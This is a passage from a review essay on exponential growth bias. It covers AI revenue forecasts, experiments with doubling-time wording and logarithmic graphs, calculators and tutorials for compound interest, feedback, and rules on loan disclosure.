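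Todd's second mistake was linearising, while his first was a wrong belief about the growth rate. His account doesn't show how much each contributed. His corrected rule works for low benchmark scores, where a model can go from 2% to 4% or from 10% to 20%, but a model that scores 60% cannot go to 120%.

Revenue forecasts were wrong again in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and that experts did somewhat better. In LEAP's surveys, experts also usually expect more progress than superforecasters when the groups disagree, although the forecasts of an eight-hour time horizon were an exception.

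Checking forecasts before their deadline biases the results towards finding them too low. If someone predicts revenue of $90 billion by December, revenue may pass that figure in July, but nobody can be sure that a forecast of $225 billion was too high until December. Todd made the $225 billion forecast for a broader group of leading companies and suspects it was too optimistic. A fair score for the panel has to include forecasts like this, as well as those about the wider economy, where Todd and most other forecasters rightly expected little visible effect on output and employment by late 2026.

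Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress towards superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the quantities it predicted had advanced at about 65% of the forecast pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

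## Trials of different wording and graphs

Clearer wording or graphs might help people who know a growth rate but misjudge where it leads, though they can't give forecasters the rate itself, such as how fast solar power will grow next year. Researchers tested several such changes from 2020 onwards, when governments and newspapers were publishing epidemic curves every day. Stating growth as a doubling time greatly improved estimates in a Swiss experiment. Studies of logarithmic scales had conflicting results, partly because researchers gave people different tasks.

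### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele ran their experiment on 25 and 26 March 2020, while schools and most shops in Switzerland were closed. The 459 participants were students of law, medicine, architecture and other subjects outside science and engineering. They read about a country with 974 cases of a disease, where the number of cases was growing by 26% a day, or doubling every three days. Hand-washing and social distancing would slow this growth to 9% a day, or doubling every eight days.

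Half the students read the growth rates and half read the doubling times. Within each half, some estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days and how many the measures would prevent. The others estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases and how much time the measures would gain. The table shows in brackets the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

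| Question | Correct value | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
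| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

In the first row, the exact answers are 999,253 for growth of 26% a day and 997,376 for a three-day doubling time. The median estimate was 67 times too low when growth was given as a daily rate and about four times too low when it was given as a doubling time.

If students linearised under both wordings, their estimates would improve only slightly. Someone who adds 26% of 974 every day expects about 8,600 cases, and someone who adds 974 every three days expects about 10,700. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, an α of about 0.3 gives the first median and about 0.75 gives the second, so the wording changed more than the period over which students added. Many of them probably started doubling. A person who doubles 1,000 eight times gets 256,000, two doublings short of the answer, whereas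 hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their head.

The three-day doubling time also suited this method, because it fits into 30 days exactly ten times. The eight-day doubling time fits 3.75 times, and rounding that up to four gives about 15,600 cases, which may be why the median for slow growth was slightly too high.

Even when given the doubling time, two-thirds of the students underestimated the growth of the fast epidemic. People may know the doubling time without using it, which would explain why Lammers and colleagues got higher estimates by asking people to estimate in steps.

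In their second paper on the same data, Schonger and Sele suggest that lenders should disclose doubling times and the final sum due, as well as the annual interest rate. They didn't test this on borrowers. A doubling time would suit a debt that nobody is paying off. At 20% a year, for example, the balance would double in just under four years. A doubling time would be of little use for a car loan, because the balance shrinks with every payment.

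### Cases avoided and time gained

Underestimating the benefit of the measures (mitigation bias) was more common in this experiment than underestimating growth. The median student who read growth rates thought the measures would avoid 8,600 cases, less than 1% of the correct value. Giving students doubling times instead raised the median to 82,000, but 87% still answered too low, not significantly fewer than with growth rates.

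The correct number of cases avoided is the number without the measures minus the number with them. Students who subtracted would have been wrong only because their two forecasts were wrong. But among students who answered the mitigation question first, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own forecasts, so many evidently didn't think to subtract.

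Asking for the two forecasts first made the answers more consistent. Schonger and Sele fitted a line relating students' mitigation answers to the difference between their two forecasts. The slope would be 1 if students subtracted correctly. When the mitigation question came first, the slope was 0.37 with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times. When the forecasts came first, it was 0.69 with growth rates and 0.81 with doubling times. These figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency, because the analysis left out students whose mitigation answer was at least as large as their forecast for fast growth. But the order of the questions was random, so the improvement is good evidence that people judge a policy more sensibly after estimating what would happen with and without it.

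Students who estimated time did much better. Their median answer for fast growth was exactly right with both wordings, and the share who underestimated growth fell from 90% to 42% with the growth-rate wording and from 67% to 21% with the doubling-time wording. Someone who added the same number of cases each day would expect a million cases after almost 11 years, so these students were clearly not doing that.

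Part of the improvement comes from asking for a number of days instead of a number of cases. Suppose a student treats growth of 26% a day as if it were 20%. If asked for the number of cases after 30 days, the student says 231,000, which is 77% too low. If asked when cases will reach a million, the student says 38 days, which is only 27% too long. But both answers underestimate growth, so the smaller error can't explain why fewer students underestimated it.

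Two other explanations are possible. The time question mentions a million cases, so people know how large the epidemic will get. And people who have no idea may guess "about a month", which happens to be correct. If guesses scatter evenly around the right answer, only half of them count as biased, even if most are far off. The 42% for growth rates is close to what such guessing would produce. The 21% for doubling times is harder to explain this way, which suggests that many students counted the ten doublings.

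The results on days gained need more caution, because exponential growth bias can make people overestimate the time that measures gain. Someone who perceives the exponent as 0.9 times its true value expects a million cases after 33 days of fast growth or 89 days of slow growth, and so a gain of 56 days instead of 50. The median student who read growth rates made this kind of error, expecting 90 days with the measures and a gain of 60. Asking about time therefore removed the typical underestimate of the benefit, but led to a smaller overestimate when students read growth rates. The medians were correct throughout only when students read doubling times and were asked about time gained.

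Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it. Of the students who forecast cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought most other participants had answered too low, yet most of these students had answered too low themselves. Among students who estimated time, 66% thought most others had named too long a period, but only a minority had. The students seem to have expected others to underestimate growth whether or not the question led most people to do so.

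### Making a forecast before a choice

An experiment on graphs also found that an extra question can improve a later judgement. In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024) first showed 640 people two curves that had reached the same total after 20 weeks. Each curve steepened, rose in a straight line or flattened out, and each person saw two different kinds.

In one version, the curves showed how many people two countries had vaccinated, and participants chose the country that would be first to vaccinate 75% of its population. If the curves continued, the steepening one would reach that level in week 31, the straight one in week 75 and the flattening one in week 281. 63% of participants chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another version, about the popularity of online videos, 62% chose correctly.

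Most people who explained their choice mentioned how fast the totals were rising, and 95% of those who did were right. Of the 82 who focused on the beginning or middle of the curves, two were right.

In a second experiment, with 545 people, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu tried to direct attention to the end of the curves. One group estimated both totals for week 25 before choosing, a comparison group read off the week 19 totals already on the graph, and a third group chose straight away. Estimating week 25 improved choices about vaccination (P < 0.001), but the improvement for videos was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.052). Choices improved most when people compared the straight and flattening vaccination curves. Of those who had made estimates, 84% chose correctly, compared with 52% of those who had not. Reading off the week 19 totals made no significant difference.

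The estimates were useful even when they were inaccurate. In one group, only 19 of 42 people placed the steepening curve's total for week 25 in the correct quarter of the answer scale. Asking for an estimate may have helped by making people notice which curve was still accelerating.

This is weak evidence about exponential growth, though. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu call the steepening curve exponential, but they made the total proportional to the cube of the number of weeks. Its weekly growth rate therefore falls from 17% in week 20 to 13% in week 25, instead of staying constant. The biggest gain also came from a pair of curves that did not include this one. The experiment shows that a short forecast can help people tell curves apart, but not whether it would help them estimate exponential growth.

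### Logarithmic scales that improved forecasts

Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a reader can forecast it with a ruler. To test whether this helps, Ciccione and colleagues asked 521 people to extend the trends in scatterplots. The trend was linear or exponential, the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, and the amount of random scatter varied. Some pointed to where a later value belonged, and others gave a number.

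People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy, whether they answered by pointing or by naming a number. If people merely hesitated to write down a number much larger than any they had seen, pointing should have removed the bias.

A logarithmic scale reduced the underestimation, and so did replacing the noisy points with a clean curve. The second result fits Ciccione and colleagues' idea that noise leads people to see exponential growth as quadratic. A health agency could therefore draw a smooth line through its daily case counts, although smoothing can hide the first days of a change in trend.

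*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) looked at a problem with newspaper graphs that show several countries together. In March 2020, a linear graph tall enough for Italy's cases made the British outbreak look flat, although it was following a similar course to Italy's. An outbreak with 200 cases rises only 2% of the way up a linear axis that ends at 10,000, but 58% of the way up a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000.

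The 122 volunteers in this experiment read an explanation of logarithmic scales and then saw graphs of the first 20 days of five invented outbreaks. They had up to two minutes per graph to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Every outbreak appeared four times, on a linear or logarithmic axis that ended at 1,000 or 10,000. The correct values ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 cases.

Overall, people underestimated growth most on the linear axis that ended at 10,000. On logarithmic graphs, the range of the axis made no difference. The logarithmic scale helped most clearly in the two slowest outbreaks, which grew by averages of 31% and 34% a day. At 31%, forecasts on logarithmic graphs were close to correct. In the three faster outbreaks, which averaged 36% to 38%, forecasts were still better on logarithmic graphs than on the linear axis that ended at 10,000, but in nearly every comparison they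 were no better than on the linear axis that ended at 1,000. Some of the benefit therefore came from avoiding an axis that compressed the data. A newspaper could also avoid this by giving each country its own linear graph.

The accurate forecasts at 31% may also have been partly luck. Growth slowed throughout every outbreak, and in the slowest one it fell from 100% on the first day to 22% at the end. The correct curve therefore bent below a straight line even on the logarithmic graph. Extending the line straight would have given too high an answer, so a person who still underestimated growth could have come close to the correct value. Hutzler and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown made the task easier.

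### Logarithmic scales that confused readers

Other researchers found that many people misread logarithmic graphs. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 Americans a graph of total COVID-19 deaths in the United States up to 18 April 2020. About half saw it on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic scale. They were asked which of two periods in late March and April had the larger increase in deaths, and 84% answered correctly with the linear scale, compared with 41% with the logarithmic scale. On a similar question about an invented infection, the team's regression implies that 92% were right with the linear scale and 10% with the logarithmic scale.

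These scores, below the 50% expected from guessing, suggest a particular misreading. If deaths rise from 4,000 to 10,000 in one week and to 20,000 in the next, the second increase is larger, at 10,000 deaths compared with 6,000. But deaths multiply by 2.5 in the first week and by 2 in the second, so the first step is taller on a logarithmic scale. A person who picks the taller step gets the question wrong, although they have correctly seen that the growth rate fell.

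The question favours the linear scale because that scale shows differences directly. The answers show that many people don't know what distances on a logarithmic axis mean, but not which scale gives a better idea of exponential growth, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the growth rate.

Romano and colleagues also asked participants to forecast total deaths one week later. The total rose from 39,014 to 54,256 that week. The average forecast was 63,429 with the linear scale and 71,250 with the logarithmic scale, so both groups overestimated the growth, the logarithmic group by more. Romano and colleagues suggest that the higher number at the top of the logarithmic axis acted as an anchor. A reader of *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), the team's summary of the experiment, pointed out that the logarithmic axis had no marks between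 10,000 and 100,000, where all the plausible answers lay. The team replied that a different logarithmic graph, or different questions, might have given better results.

Romano and colleagues conclude that the scale also changes people's worries and policy preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The table gives the P values for comparing the groups directly and after all the team's statistical adjustments.

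| Attitude | Linear group, after adjustments | P, direct comparison | P, after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the health crisis | Higher | 0.081 | 0.038 |
| Support for closing non-essential businesses | Lower | 0.621 | 0.012 |
| Preferred reopening date | Later | 0.464 | 0.037 |
| Intended use of free masks | Lower | 0.970 | 0.029 |
| Support for a tax to pay for masks | Higher | 0.780 | 0.046 |

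None of the direct comparisons reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. They are more trustworthy than the adjusted comparisons because Romano and colleagues assigned the graphs at random. The adjusted comparisons control for whether people understood the graph, which depended heavily on the scale they saw. Among people who got the question about the invented infection wrong, those with a linear graph were a confused minority of their group, while those with a logarithmic graph were typical of theirs. Comparing the attitudes of such different people can create a difference that the graphs didn't cause.

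Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found that the type of graph had no effect on attitudes. In early April 2020 they showed 2,500 Canadians a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. The three groups gave nearly the same answers about staying at home and about when people would return to work. More than half of the participants gave stay-at-home orders the highest possible rating, so the more dramatic linear graph could hardly have increased support. The more reassuring logarithmic graph could still have lowered it, but did not. Canadians may have already seen so many graphs of both kinds that one more had no effect.

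The best evidence that logarithmic scales reduce concern comes from *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021), which reports a series of experiments with online workers. In one, 265 people rated the epidemic in four countries on seven-point scales. Speed of growth was rated 5.3 on average with linear graphs and 4.5 with logarithmic ones. The ratings for danger were much closer, at 5.85 and 5.67. Support for strict measures was also slightly lower with logarithmic graphs, at 5.16 compared with 5.42, but intentions to wear masks and avoid other people did not differ. In a larger experiment with 891 people and more sensitive questions, those intentions were lower too.

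A lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake, because no rating of danger or speed is objectively correct. Where an epidemic has begun to slow, a logarithmic graph makes that easier to see. But the gentle slope itself also seems to have reassured people, because Ryan and Evers found lower ratings even for countries where the line on the logarithmic graph was still nearly straight, meaning that growth had barely slowed.

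Ryan and Evers showed some participants a video of just under two minutes explaining logarithmic graphs, and others a video about painting. The explanation reduced the difference in ratings between the two scales but didn't eliminate it. In the experiment with 265 people, only 43% could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph after reading an explanation.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Ryan and Evers asked 266 people to forecast case totals for four countries up to ten days ahead, and 78% of forecasts from linear graphs and 77% from logarithmic graphs were too low. Their planned tests found no significant difference in accuracy. They then limited extreme answers more strictly, analysed all the forecasts together and found larger errors with logarithmic graphs. They had a sensible reason for the change, since the original method had left obvious outliers in the data, but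 the later finding deserves less confidence because it depends on a change of plan.

The larger experiment supports the revised analysis. Errors were bigger with logarithmic graphs for all four countries, but the forecasts were not consistently higher or lower. Logarithmic graphs may therefore make people's forecasts more scattered without pushing them in one direction. This is plausible because misjudging a point on a logarithmic axis by just a tenth of the distance between 10,000 and 100,000 changes the answer by about a quarter.

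### Results that recur across experiments

Stating growth as a doubling time is the most promising change of wording, but the evidence for it, and for asking about time gained, comes from one experiment, because Schonger and Sele's two papers use the same answers. The participants were students who estimated the spread of an invented epidemic without a calculator, so the size of the improvement might be quite different for other people or for debts. Step-by-step prompts have better support because they raised estimates in both the American and the German experiments during the pandemic.

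The most consistent finding about graphs is that people have difficulty reading logarithmic scales. Romano and colleagues found this among Americans, Ryan and Evers among online workers, and Menge and colleagues among the ecologists they surveyed. The students in Vilnius had the same difficulty.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether these scales reduce exponential growth bias. Hutzler and colleagues found less underestimation, as did Ciccione and colleagues. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that students forecast too few cases from a linear graph and too many from a logarithmic one. Ryan and Evers found more underestimation with the logarithmic graph. They showed 403 people an invented outbreak that followed an exact exponential curve, and 77% of forecasts from the logarithmic graph were too low, compared with 67% from the linear one.

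Preparation might explain some of the disagreement, because Hutzler and colleagues' volunteers first read about logarithmic scales and then practised repeatedly with graphs. The length of the forecast may matter too. Over a few days, an exponential curve is nearly straight on either scale, so a logarithmic graph helps little and is harder to read. None of the experiments varied both preparation and the length of the forecast, so neither explanation is certain.

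Ryan and Evers asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double. People with logarithmic graphs did no better than people with linear ones, even though a steeper line on a logarithmic graph always means faster growth. Levy and Tasoff offered a linear graph to people answering questions about savings, but it did not eliminate the bias.

Romano and colleagues recommend showing the public linear graphs, or both scales together. They considered testing the two scales side by side but chose to put more people in each of their two groups instead, so their experiment doesn't show whether adding a second graph would reduce or increase the confusion.

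## Trials of teaching, calculators and other aids

Even when a problem is worded better, people still have to estimate growth by intuition. Researchers have also tried giving people calculators, teaching them the formula for compound growth and telling them how far off their answers were. Calculators and short lessons greatly improve answers to simple problems. There is much less evidence that the improvement lasts, or that it changes what people do with their money.

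### Errors that a calculator removes

Cordes and colleagues tested 76 business students at a German university who had studied compound interest the year before. The students answered 14 questions about household finance with only pen and paper, then again with a pocket calculator. They could earn up to €15 for an accurate answer. In the first round, they also said how much they would pay to have their later calculator answer count instead.

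The table shows the four levels of difficulty. An answer counts as close if it is within 10% of the correct value.

| Example of question | Close answers, no calculator | Close answers, calculator | Extra earnings from calculator | Average offer for calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of one investment | 11% | 89% | €8.23 | €8.27 |
| Gap between two investments | 5% | 87% | €8.00 | €8.62 |
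| Growth of an investment after fees | 8% | 78% | €7.49 | €8.78 |
| Yearly deposits in a savings plan | 2% | 10% | €1.62 | €8.65 |

In the first three rows, a student who knows the formula P × (1 + i)^t needs help only with the arithmetic. The savings plan is harder because each deposit grows for a different length of time. If someone deposits D at the end of every year, the first deposit grows for t − 1 years and the last earns nothing. Adding up all the deposits with their interest gives

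D × [(1 + i)^t − 1] / i

Deposits of 100 a year at 10% grow to about 16,400 after 30 years. A student who doesn't know the formula for regular deposits might put the total, 3,000, into the formula for a single deposit and get about 52,300, as if the saver had paid in everything at the start. A calculator makes that mistake easier to make. Students who used one also overestimated their accuracy, giving their savings-plan answers an average 59% chance of being close when only 10% were.

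Most adults know less about compound interest than these students. In *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, Foltice (2025) asked 354 Americans about an account holding $30,000 and about a car that costs $30,000 today and whose price rises with inflation. The growth rates were the same for both, so the correct values were also the same.

| Question, over 30 years | Correct value | Median, no calculator | Median, calculator | Correct with calculator |
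|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings at 5% | $129,658 | $81,500 | $124,242 | 36% |
| Savings at 10% | $523,482 | $125,000 | $300,000 | 39% |
| Car price at 5% | $129,658 | $75,000 | $88,214 | 29% |
| Car price at 10% | $523,482 | $120,000 | $150,000 | 31% |

Without a calculator, people's median estimate of the car price was exactly the linear answer. Even with one, more than 60% of people got each question wrong. Some people calculated the savings balance correctly but got the car price wrong because they didn't recognise that the same keystrokes would solve both.

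A calculator can make people's answers about debt worse. In *In Equations We Trust?*, Foltice and Langer (2017) asked people about loans repaid gradually, and some of those with a calculator persistently gave answers above the amount originally borrowed. One likely explanation is that they treated the loan as savings. For example, the $6,000 car loan at 15% has a balance of about $3,400 after two years of payments, but the savings formula gives about $8,000.

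An earlier version of *In Equations We Trust?* (Foltice and Langer, 2016) attributed absurd answers about debt to people who knew the savings formula and applied a variant of it. The published version reports the same absurd answers among people who didn't know the formula, so knowing it isn't the whole cause. People with a calculator seem to trust its output even when a moment's thought would rule it out.

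### Teaching the formula

People who know the savings formula also tend to estimate savings better without a calculator. Foltice and Langer (2017) found that this advantage extended to somewhat harder problems about paying off a loan. As with their American students, though, those who knew the formula may simply have been better with numbers.

After the questions about savings and car prices, Foltice gave everyone a five- to ten-minute tutorial. A randomly chosen half learned to enter the formula into a calculator. The other half experimented with a spreadsheet that calculated the result from any growth rate and number of years. Both groups then answered the 30-year questions again, first without help and then with it.

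Foltice scores each answer with a parameter θ, which is 1 for a linear answer and 0 for a correct one. An answer with a bias of θ equals

P × [1 + (it)^θ × ((1 + i)^t − 1)^(1−θ)]

For the account that grows from 100 to 1,745 over 30 years, a θ of 1 gives 400, a θ of 0.66 gives 635 and a θ of 0.30 gives 1,087.

When people used a calculator or spreadsheet, the share of correct answers rose from 34% before the tutorial to 64% after it. Among the 188 people who had got no calculations right before the tutorial, the median θ fell from 1 to 0. Estimates made without aids also improved, but more for car prices than for savings. For savings, the median θ in the whole sample was 0.66 after the tutorial, compared with 0.83 and 0.97 on the two 30-year questions before it. For car prices, it fell from 1 to 0, and the average answer was slightly too high afterwards.

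The group with the spreadsheet got 68% of its answers right, compared with 60.5% for the group with the formula. This was the only significant difference between the two groups in the main comparison, and it was modest given that spreadsheet users only had to enter the right numbers in the right cells.

The tutorial probably taught less than these gains suggest. Everyone took it, so there was no untreated group to show how much people improve on a second attempt. In an experiment by Levy and Tasoff, students who received no help raised their average score from $7.89 to $11.33 when they answered the same questions again, though only the second attempt counted for money. Foltice's participants had also worked on identical 30-year problems with a calculator shortly before the tutorial. Some may have remembered the results, which would explain why the median answer about car prices was exactly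 right without a calculator.

The improvement on car prices also doesn't show that the training transfers to other topics, because the tutorial included a worked example about the price of a car. A test of transfer would use a topic the tutorial left out, such as loans or epidemics. Foltice names the lack of a retest weeks later as a limitation.

Trials of other lessons suggest how much improvement to expect. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies whose results they could combine, the average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who received such a lesson would do better than about 60% of students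 who hadn't.

The rise from 34% to 64% correct in Foltice's study equals about 0.7 standard deviations by a common conversion. Part of the difference is probably real, because people can learn the formula for compound growth in minutes, whereas a calculator can't correct confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The rest could be due to the study's lack of a control group.

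Even the average of 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result. They also found some risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, and they couldn't tell whether students used what they learned outside the classroom.

### Learning from feedback

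With feedback, unlike a lesson, people see how wrong they were and have to work out why themselves. It may not teach them about every kind of exponential change at once. Cordes and colleagues report that MacKinnon and Wearing (1991), in *Feedback and the Forecasting of Exponential Change*, found that people judge exponential growth and a decline that levels off with systematically different accuracy.

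Without a calculator, the German students' median answer was 54% too low when they had to say what an investment would grow to, and 41% too high when they had to work backwards, for example from a future sum to its value today. Both errors come from underestimating growth. Someone who learns from feedback on the first kind of question only that their answers are too low will raise all their answers, and will then do worse on the second kind.

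In an experiment on volatile investments by Ensthaler and colleagues, most students still overestimated the median price after five rounds with feedback. Feedback worked better in Banerjee and Majumdar's study of COVID-19 case predictions, but it also gave people newer case numbers, which left them less growth to predict.

Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, offer better evidence that people can retain what they learn from feedback. Participants in their two experiments overestimated future inflation. Telling them the actual rate made their forecasts more accurate and less overconfident, and the improvement remained after the feedback stopped.

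This was a lesson about the growth rate, though, and knowing the rate can make a long-range forecast worse. Suppose inflation will be 5%, but a person expects 6% and adds the same amount every year. They predict that the $30,000 car will cost $84,000 in 30 years. The correct value is about $130,000. If feedback corrects their rate to 5%, their prediction falls to $75,000, which is less accurate because the overestimated rate had offset part of their exponential growth bias.

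### Why people leave tools unused

Anyone with a phone can find a compound-interest calculator, so the bias should do little harm if people know when they need one. In *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff measured how much students at the Claremont Colleges in California thought that help was worth. For an answer r to a question with correct value c, a student earned, in dollars,

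25 − 100 × (1 − r/c)²

or nothing if this was negative. For example, $100 that grows by 10% a period reaches $259 after ten periods. A student who linearises says $200 and earns $19.76, so knowing the correct answer would be worth $5.24 to that student.

Before answering questions for money, students named the most they would pay for the correct answer and for a spreadsheet. A computer then drew a random price for some students, who bought the help if the price was below their limit. Since a student's limit didn't affect the price, nobody could gain by naming a false limit. The researchers randomly assigned most of the others to work alone or to use the spreadsheet for free.

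The 48 students who worked alone earned an average of $11.33 per question, so the correct answer was worth $13.67 to them, but they had offered only $5.70 for it. Levy and Tasoff calculate that 86% of these students overestimated how well they would do.

The students were also too optimistic about the spreadsheet, but here their optimism led them to offer too much. Those who received it had offered $4.59 for it but earned just 14 cents more per question than those who worked alone. On nearly half the questions, students offered as much for the spreadsheet as for the correct answer, as though they expected no trouble using it.

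The experiment can't show that spreadsheets are useless. The spreadsheet group had only 36 students, who had never seen the program before and had done somewhat worse on their unpaid first attempt. Their average α, the share of interest they allowed to compound, was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for students without help. That gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the average effect of debiasing lessons, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that students expected more from the spreadsheet than they got.

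The most biased students were also the most overconfident, so the people who most need help may be the least likely to look for it. Part of this link follows from how Levy and Tasoff measured overconfidence, since a student who gets everything right can't overestimate their earnings. Students who had taken at least two advanced mathematics courses were about $4.80 less overconfident per question, about half because they answered more accurately and half because they offered more for help. This fits the idea that experts are better at knowing when to calculate, although people who choose such courses may already have been more aware of their limits.

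The German students also overestimated themselves. Without a calculator, they gave their answers an average 37% chance of being close, but only 8% were. Yet Cordes and colleagues found that they offered too much for the calculator, €8.52 when it was worth €7.04. Their offers barely depended on the kind of question, and they offered only 8 cents more for every extra euro the calculator would earn them. Their offers depended far more on how unsure they felt. A student with no confidence in an answer offered €5.57 more than one who was certain of it.

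This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people don't want help, because the researchers had drawn the students' attention to a calculator and asked how sure they were just before asking for a price. A person choosing a loan at home gets no such prompt. Cordes and colleagues suggest warning people just before a financial decision that their intuition is unreliable. This might get more people to use a calculator, but it wouldn't help them judge when a calculator can't help, which is what the students got wrong.

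A business could in principle profit by selling good advice to biased customers, but Levy and Tasoff point out that large American investment companies already give away vast amounts of guidance, and few people use it. Lenders have little reason to educate borrowers. Suppose a lender attracts customers with a cheap loan and makes its profit from those who fail to foresee how fast an unpaid balance grows. An honest rival could explain this, but it would win no business by doing so, because customers who understand can take the cheap loan, repay it on time and leave the others to pay for it.

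### Pension contributions and loan rules

*Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions* (Song, 2020) reports a field experiment in rural China in which explaining compound interest to people raised their pension contributions by roughly 40%. The effect was larger among those who had underestimated compound interest than among those who had overestimated it.

That difference matters because a lesson on compound interest can also simply encourage people to save. Encouragement should affect both groups, while a better understanding should mainly affect those who had underestimated the benefit of saving. Song's experiment is therefore the best evidence that correcting the bias changes a real financial decision, whereas the surveys could only show that biased people had saved less.

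The effect of such a lesson on retirement savings depends on how long people keep contributing more. If someone contributes 40% more for one year out of twenty and then returns to their old contribution, their total deposits rise by only 2%.

Larger contributions also don't prove that people are making better decisions. Levy and Tasoff cite research by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2014) in which financial education changed people's behaviour without making them better off. A poor household persuaded by a lesson to save more may go short of money it needs now. To judge a lesson, researchers have to check whether it raises saving only among people who had been saving too little.

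Governments can also protect borrowers by requiring lenders to disclose interest rates. The main evidence comes from Stango and Zinman, who found that after Congress weakened enforcement of rate disclosure under the Truth in Lending Act, households prone to misjudging interest rates paid more for loans from finance companies. Levy and Tasoff describe the result as mandatory disclosure narrowing the gap between biased and unbiased borrowers.

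These were real loans, and the protection depended on enforcement rather than on borrowers remembering a lesson. The rule also addresses only one error, misjudging the interest rate when working it out from the payments. A borrower who knows that a debt grows by 20% a year can still misjudge how much they will owe.

For this reason Teichman and Zamir want lenders to state the cost of a loan in dollars whenever possible. A dollar figure needs no further calculation, unlike a growth rate or even the doubling times that Schonger and Sele tested. On its own, though, it can make a short loan look cheap. A $1,000 loan that costs $50 for a month seems better than one that costs $100 for a year, but renewing the monthly loan for a year costs $600. Borrowers comparing loans of different lengths also need the annual rate.

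Teichman and Zamir also suggest a rule on compounding, under which lenders couldn't add interest to the debt more often than the borrower has to make a payment. On a $100 loan at 1% a day, repaid in one sum after 30 days, the interest would be $30 under this rule, compared with $34.78 under daily compounding. A lender could recover the difference by charging 1.16% a day, but a borrower who linearises, multiplying the daily rate by the number of days, would then get the right cost. The rule would protect only borrowers who pay on time, since interest could still compound on missed payments. It is a legal proposal that hasn't been tested in a trial.

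### Help for forecasters and technology experts

Forecasters usually need help with more than arithmetic. For instance, people's forecasts of British COVID-19 cases did not clearly improve when a simulation did the compounding for them. Training in forecasting is meant to improve the judgements that go into the calculation.

The best-known test comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Mellers et al. randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. The training improved their accuracy, but the tournament's questions did not require calculating compound growth. They generally concerned geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill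 someone in 2013, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

The result therefore doesn't show whether training reduces exponential growth bias. The advice to look at similar past events could help, because a forecaster who looks up earlier products that spread quickly may stop extrapolating in a straight line. But in February 2020 it could have misled a forecaster who looked up earlier outbreaks, most of which stayed small. It would be easy to test the training directly by giving forecasters problems with a stated growth rate before and after it and comparing their answers with those of an untrained group.

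Meng and colleagues found trend models more accurate than experts at forecasting technology, but these models need past data on costs and production. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* points out that new technologies have little such data, and that experts' direct estimates of their costs are especially poor. Better ways of eliciting experts' estimates would be most useful for these technologies.

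Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, propose going back and forth between two kinds of expert. Engineers and scientists judge the technology, while experts in public policy and how technologies spread judge what might speed it up or hold it back. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

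Wider ranges are probably an improvement, because actual costs have so often fallen outside experts' ranges. But the pilot didn't show that the forecasts were closer to the truth, and experts can widen their ranges without correcting for exponential growth bias. Suppose a cost will fall from 100 to 33 in five years, and an expert who underestimates the growth of production predicts 56, with a range of 50 to 62. A briefing might persuade the expert to give a range of 30 to 82 instead. The new range contains the true cost, but its midpoint is still 56, so an energy planner who enters the midpoint into a model will get the same result as before.
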